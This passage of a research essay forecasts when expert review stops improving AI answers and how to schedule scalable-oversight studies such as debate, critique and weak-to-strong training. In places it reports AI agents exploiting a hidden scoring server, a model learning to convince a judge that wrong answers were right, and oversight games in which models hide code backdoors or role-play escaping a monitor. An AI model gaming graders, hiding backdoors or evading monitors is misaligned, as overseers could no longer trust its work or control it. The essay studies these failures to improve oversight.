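| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | An AI system first ranked above them by July 2026 |
| All | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | Parity was likely by July 2026 |

The results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Every projection was within about four months of the actual date. This is impressive, but the intervals were so wide that they would have contained the actual date even if the projections had been much further off. The projections were also inconsistent. If models matched superforecasters on both types of question by June, they should also have matched them on the average by then, not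 in November. This is probably because different models led on each type, so each trend line was fitted to different points.

The projected date was nearly right, but the trend was also based on models with simple prompts and no access to news. By contrast, the leading system in July, from a company called Cassi AI, wrote its own sub-questions, searched for current information and combined several models' forecasts.

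July's result was also a statistical tie, since the test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are not the novel problems that clients bring to human forecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasting, but the objection is fair.

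These dates are about parity. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested something closer to expert review. On market questions, forecasters can see a recent market price, so they start from a good answer and can improve it or make it worse. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters came close, with a small lead on 57 questions (p = 0.017 before correction).

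ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on a 100-point index without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. So most AI systems made their starting answer worse, whereas the experts may have improved theirs slightly. Nobody has reported the equivalent test, in which superforecasters revise the best AI system's forecasts.

Another series shows how badly a straight-line projection can fail. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in four consecutive quarters from mid-2024. A line fitted to those scores falls by about 3.5 points a quarter and reaches about −30 in early 2026. The actual score was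 −1.25, followed by −0.26 in the summer.

Metaculus notes that the early scores were so uncertain that the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout. The sensible conclusion in mid-2025 was that no trend could be fitted reliably, even though software would have produced one.

### Growth rates and the record of extrapolation

People have predicted benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the best scores at the end of 2025.

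| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |

The misses look larger when measured in error rates, which a zero-gain forecast uses. Forecasters expected 38% errors on Cybench, and the result was 18%. On SWE-bench Verified they expected 12%, and the result was 19%. If errors halve every year, progress was about 13 months ahead of the forecast on Cybench and eight months behind on SWE-bench Verified, though the forecast covered only one year.

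Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the SWE-bench score down, since other analyses put the share of faulty questions at 5–10%. OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16.4% of the benchmark's questions, which makes it more plausible that they did lower the score.

A curve that fits past data closely can still miss later results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an S-shaped curve fitted to a model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, during the first 80,000 training steps. The curve fitted those data well but overestimated accuracy at 1.4 million steps by about 11 percentage points. On Winogrande, a similar test, the error was only about two points. These curves project over training steps, but the warning also applies to projections over calendar time.

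Fitting an S-curve also requires estimating its ceiling, which is hard to do from early data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in the early part of the curve can lead to wildly different ceilings. METR therefore fits an exponential trend to the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

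METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares how quickly AI time horizons grow in different domains. In science questions, contest mathematics and software, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer's visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

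These growth rates determine how fast the odds in the worked example rise. METR's usual fit implies that each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. The odds therefore grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year if the time horizon doubles every six months, and about 37 if it doubles every two months. At these rates, the fivefold rise in the worked example, from 4 to 1 to 20 to 1, would take between five and 16 months.

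The conversion assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI by a constant amount. METR found that this relationship weakened on GPQA as models approached the top of the scale, which is where expert review usually stops helping. METR also says that it would need many more tasks to measure the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time. Most of the evidence on growth rates therefore comes from tasks that models still often fail.

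### Estimates for the five domains

Of the five domains, only science question answering has enough dated scores on a fixed test to fit a line. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of the six GPQA Diamond scores given earlier implies that the models' odds of being right rose by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

No expert has reviewed these answers, so the catch rate and false-override rate are assumptions. The line puts the zero-gain date in about April 2025 if a reviewer's catch rate is five times their false-override rate, in spring 2026 if it is 20 times, and in early 2027 if it is 50 times. The line predicts 97.3% for GPT-6 Astra, a point above its actual score, so the last date may be too early.

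| Domain | Evidence | Parity date passed? | Zero-gain date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Doctors' edits of two generations of answers to health questions; several diagnosis trials with different models and cases | Yes for written questions and most written cases | September 2024 to April 2025 for written questions; cannot be fitted for treatment or imaging | Moderate for written questions, low elsewhere |
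| Law | One review experiment, with students and GPT-4.1 | Yes for research and extracting facts; unclear for complex drafting and judging | Cannot be fitted | Low |
| Mathematics | Thousands of problems attempted, but no repeated test of human reviewers | Yes on many research problems | Passed for checking steps that Lean has accepted; cannot be fitted for prose proofs or formal statements | High for accepted steps, low elsewhere |
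| Coding | One experiment on short programs in 2024; maintainers' reviews of 2024–2025 models | Yes for finding bugs in short programs; unclear for large changes | By mid-2024 for finding more bugs in short programs; cannot be fitted for design or large changes | Moderate for short programs, low elsewhere |
| Science questions | Six dated model scores on GPQA; no expert reviews | Yes, in about September 2024 | April 2025 to spring 2026 if *c* is 5 to 20 times *f* | Low, because both rates are assumed |

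The medical dates come from comparing results before and after the change, not from fitting a trend. The coding date applies only to OpenAI's contractors. In mathematics, Lean has replaced one part of the reviewer's job, so that date is weak evidence of how well mathematicians would catch errors without Lean.

### What most often spoils a forecast

A test can change while its name stays the same. Superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions once, in July 2024, but Dominus found that their published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. ForecastBench rescaled the index as its pool of questions changed. A trend fitted to those numbers would have suggested that the superforecasters were getting worse. The leaderboard also switched from Brier scores to the index in March without changing the column names. A forecaster should keep the raw answers and rescore all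 of them whenever the scoring method changes.

The experts can also change between tests. ForecastBench compared new AI systems with 39 people's forecasts from two years earlier, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In medicine, replacing generalists with specialists between two trials could look like a fall in the model's relative ability. Testing some of the same experts each time would show how much of the change in results came from the change in experts.

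Tests also stop being useful once models make few errors on them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks tend to reach the top of their scale within one to three years, about as long as the worked forecast lasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put many tests on a common scale, so that a trend can continue after models reach the top of any single test. Epoch AI then fits a curve for each test that converts a model's general ability into an expected score. A forecaster could project general ability over time and use such a curve to estimate accuracy in one domain. The forecaster would still need fresh reviews to estimate the catch rate, because a general scale doesn't measure whether an expert can spot the remaining errors.

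Published results probably make progress look faster than it is. METR suggests that researchers may create benchmarks mainly for skills that are about to improve. Companies also choose which comparisons to announce. Even with honest reporting, the first system to outscore the experts may be partly lucky. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that, with enough evaluations, one system will eventually do so by chance. Requiring a second test on new questions before recording a parity date would remove much of the bias from luck.

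Finally, reviewers may lose skill as they rely on AI, which researchers have observed in endoscopists. If the catch rate in the worked example fell by 10% a year as a result, review would stop helping after about 22 months instead of 25, or after about 18 months if it fell by 25% a year. Relying on AI could affect new experts more than experienced ones, because they may never do enough unaided work to learn what an error looks like.

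A catch rate can fall because reviewers have become worse or because the model's errors have become harder to find. To tell these causes apart, a team could save a set of errors from an old model and mix different ones into reviewers' work each year. If reviewers catch fewer of the old errors than before, they have lost skill, and regular practice without AI might restore it. If they catch as many old errors but fewer new ones, such practice is unlikely to help much.

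## Using the dates to order oversight research

A sandwiching study tests whether people who know less than a model can use an oversight method to get expert-quality work from it. To score the results, researchers need answers that are more accurate than the model's. Before the parity date, experts can write those answers unaided. Between parity and the zero-gain date, they can still produce them by correcting the model's answers. After the zero-gain date, the corrected answers are no better than the model's, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the oversight method worked. That date is therefore the deadline for running such a study on a frontier model, unless researchers can score the results with a proof, a test or a later outcome.

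### A scheduling rule

For each planned study, a team can calculate

slack = months until the zero-gain date − months the study takes.

| Months until the date | Months the study takes | Slack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | Start now |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | Can wait |
| 5 | 9 | −4 | Too late, so use a substitute |

If one team has to run both the six-month and 12-month studies, it can meet both deadlines by running the shorter one first, finishing them in months 6 and 18. If it runs the longer one first, it will miss the six-month study's deadline by a wide margin.

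The nine-month study could instead use an older model whose answers experts still improve. The team could also split the study. If collecting the experts' answers takes three months, the team can collect them now and test the oversight method later, provided it can still run today's model. Developers retire old models, so this is safest with a model whose weights the team has downloaded.

Because the dates are uncertain, the team should also calculate slack from the early end of the forecast. The worked forecast of 25 months had a 95% interval of about 15 to 38 months, so a 14-month study would have 11 months of slack by the central estimate but only about one by the early end. If the catch rate halved every year, the date would arrive after 13 months, one month before the study finished.

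For most kinds of expert work, nobody can fit a date, but it would be a mistake to assume that the date is therefore far off. A small trial in which experts review a current model's answers would at least show whether their review still improves those answers.

Slack measures a study's urgency but not its importance. To estimate importance, a team can rate the stakes from 1 to 5, estimate from 0 to 1 how much of what it learns would carry over to other domains, and multiply the two. Suppose the 12-month study would take 15 months, so one team can't finish both. If the six-month study is about routine contracts (stakes 2, transfer 0.3), it scores 0.6. If the longer study is about planning medical treatment (stakes 5, transfer 0.4), it scores 2.0, and the team should run it even though the contracts study is more urgent.

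Treatment planning is a good candidate in reality too, since errors can kill and physicians can probably still fill gaps in a model's plans. For biology and chemistry questions, it may be too late, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found models well ahead of PhD-level experts. That finding shows only that the parity date has passed, though, so expert review may still improve the models' answers.

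### Methods for each stage

| Stage | Methods | What the methods rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the zero-gain date | Expert labels, sealed test sets, measurements of catch rates | Experts who can reliably correct the model |
| Near the date | Routing, evidence-only help | Experts who are still right on some questions the model gets wrong |
| After the date | Debate, critique, weak-to-strong training, machine checking | Supervision by people, models or programs that don't need to know the answer |

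Expert labels are the correct answers, or verdicts on a model's answers, that experts write down while they still know better than the model. They remain useful for years, and their quality can greatly affect a model's score, as the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam showed.

Some of these labels should go into a test set that nobody uses in training. In the discussion of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra endorses keeping experts and their data completely out of training. Otherwise, an oversight method might seem to work only because the experts' knowledge leaked into it.

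Hiding the labels isn't enough if people or models can keep submitting answers and seeing their scores. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept the test labels on a separate server, but their AI agents still found ways to exploit the scoring. Limiting submissions suppressed this only when the limit was very strict, at roughly ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

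Measuring catch rates shows whether people are correcting the model's errors or just accepting its answer when they don't know the answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues suspected that participants in the 2022 sandwiching trial were just accepting the model's answers in this way.

Near the date, a team can send experts only the questions the model is likely to get wrong, and show them evidence without the model's verdict. This combination gave Jain and colleagues their best result, 91.3%. They also found that showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no significant difference to the raters' accuracy, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. The raters may have ignored the arguments. Specialists who can no longer answer a whole question may still be able to rule out options, and Yin and colleagues base their method on this.

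In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw may recognise it when an opponent points it out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

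The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. With only two options, 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The debate helped people, but they still scored far below GPT-5.2, which got about 85% on such claims before reading any debate. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%. AISI also notes that in earlier OpenAI trials with people, malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language.

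Developers can also use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The model wrote a solution in one role and criticised it in another, and each role earned reward for convincing the judge. Without the critic, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong solutions were correct, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

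With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed high. Training with a machine-checked answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But the team had to penalise critiques that exceeded a set limit of at most 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more.

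A full debate may be unnecessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems and found that a single critique provided most of the benefit. On three pairs, adding a critic lowered the share of wrong answers the judge endorsed by 7.3 to 10 percentage points (a higher catch rate), while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before (a similar false-override rate).

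On the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. A team can test both conditions before the zero-gain date, while experts can still provide the answer key. For judges too weak to follow the arguments, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points the judge can check.

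*Critique* can also come from a weaker model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model commented on a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revised them. This raised the stronger model's score on 60 competition mathematics problems from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, another model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

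Part of the improvement may have come from a second try. With 16 attempts at each IFEval task, the model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without critiques, and on 88.0% even with critiques that the researchers had chosen, where possible, because they had led it to change a right answer to a wrong one. Jin and colleagues also trained models on useful critiques, but they selected those by checking whether the revised answers were correct, which requires an answer key that may not exist after the zero-gain date.

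*Weak-to-strong training* teaches a strong model using a weaker model's answers, in the hope that it will learn the task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. Researchers measure the performance gap between the weaker model and the same strong model trained on correct answers, then calculate how much of that gap the method closes. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers, working with small open models, closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% in another five days, for about $18,000.

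Claude's methods came from work on chat data. The best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding, and the second-best made coding results worse. A team should therefore test a method in a second domain before scoring it highly for transfer.

*Machine checking* replaces the judge with a program such as Lean. Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Machine checking is the best option after the zero-gain date where it is possible, but no program can verify a legal argument or a treatment plan in the same way.

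*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. If expert review stopped improving a model's answers tomorrow, the developer would therefore have to rely on methods with little record outside research.

### How success falls as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They used four games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it:

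- In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis.
- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify a secret killer among them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful function in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the Guard plays its monitor.

The researchers gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the two players' ratings are *G* and *H*, then

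the Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and one chance in 11 when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at fooling a judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, because more capable attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

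A weak model could also oversee a much stronger one in stages, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so if two stages each have a 70% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 49%. The table gives Engels and colleagues' estimates for a 400-point gap in general Elo, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
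|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. At a 400-point gap, debate was barely better than guessing, even though its success rate was much higher than the other games'. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

All the players were models, so these percentages can't be applied to physicians or lawyers. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might do it better. The debaters never colluded against the judge. The backdoors had to get past automated tests but were often obvious to people, and the escapes were role play. Chatbot Arena votes reflect which answers people like as well as how capable the models are. The estimates for several stages assume that an error at one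 stage doesn't make the next more likely to fail.

So 9.4% isn't the chance of controlling any real system. The finding that a method can work at a small gap and fail at a larger one is more useful for planning, so a sandwiching study should report the size of the gap between the overseers and the model.

### Whether researchers could wait and use older models

Delaying an experiment may do no harm, although the scheduling rule assumes it does. In 2028, researchers could still test an oversight method on a 2024 model that experts outperform. They could also handicap capable overseers by giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts, as one commenter on Cotra's proposal suggested. Bowman and colleagues did something similar when they gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a long story. Researchers could also replace the people with a small model, which can shorten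 an experiment from weeks to hours.

Cotra's own argument partly supports this objection. If a method works in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, Cotra sees no particular reason for it to stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. If that is right, most of the research could use models that experts still outperform, and missing a date on the newest model would matter little.

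But results from weaker models often fail to carry over to stronger ones. When Elasky and colleagues tested debate on five pairs, it made no difference for two of them, both among the less capable. A team that had tested only those two would have abandoned a method that worked on the strongest models. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the strongest pairs also worked on different problems, but teams that test only weaker models still risk making this mistake.

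Using models in place of people can be misleading too. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A team using Sonnet 4 as a stand-in would have wrongly concluded that debate doesn't help people. Using a small model as the stand-in may not test oversight at all unless researchers make the larger model mislead it, because otherwise the small model's best strategy is to accept every answer.

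Model size also matters in weak-to-strong training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the teacher and student were closer in size. One of the top methods from Wen and colleagues' agents worked well on small models but improved Claude Sonnet 4's results by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out enough of what Sonnet knew, so a better attempt might succeed.

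Artificially weakening a model can cause further problems. Kenton and colleagues compare their debate training with another team's, in which the model had nearly mastered the problems from the start. That team limited how much the model could reason, and its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems without limiting reasoning, and debate reduced this kind of cheating. The models and training methods also differed, so the limit on reasoning may not fully explain the different results.

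Some methods do carry over to larger models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a method for reducing deception that still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But the study covers only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and it warns that the results may not extend to research that is harder to supervise.

The objection holds for developing methods. Researchers can use old models to find confusing instructions, train staff and compare designs, and a team that has rehearsed this way will need less time on a frontier model, which leaves more slack in its schedule. But old models are a poor basis for rejecting a method, and only a trial on the new model, which has a deadline, can measure how often experts catch that model's errors.

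The best plan is therefore to run the same test on several older generations, and on the newest model while experts can still score it. If the results hardly change between generations, it is reasonable to expect the method to keep working for a while after the zero-gain date. If they vary widely, waiting and using an old model would have been a mistake.

### Questions about what people want

A zero-gain date makes sense only if the right answer doesn't depend on what the reviewer thinks. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that people will remain the source of information about human values however capable models become, because values change and a model is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. A group could discuss a series of hard cases, have a model turn the group's answers into draft rules, and then criticise the draft,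 which would go further than a quick survey.

One critic replies that a committee reviewing a model's proposal is a physical system, so a model that is good at predicting such systems could predict the committee's verdict and act on it. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. The critic also thinks that a real committee would be easier to manipulate, and that trying to make people "more accurate" about their values isn't a good plan because people are too inconsistent.

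The critic is probably right that predictions could replace most of the questions, but only people's actual answers can show whether the predictions are accurate. If a model correctly predicted a committee's verdict on all 300 randomly chosen questions, its error rate on questions of that kind would probably be below 1%. A new kind of decision would need a new sample. Auditing predictions would still take far fewer people than making every decision.

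Experts' accuracy doesn't set a deadline for research on these questions, so most of it can wait until teams have finished more time-sensitive studies. The exception is recording what people want, which has to happen before they have relied on AI advice for years, because their later answers may partly reflect that advice.
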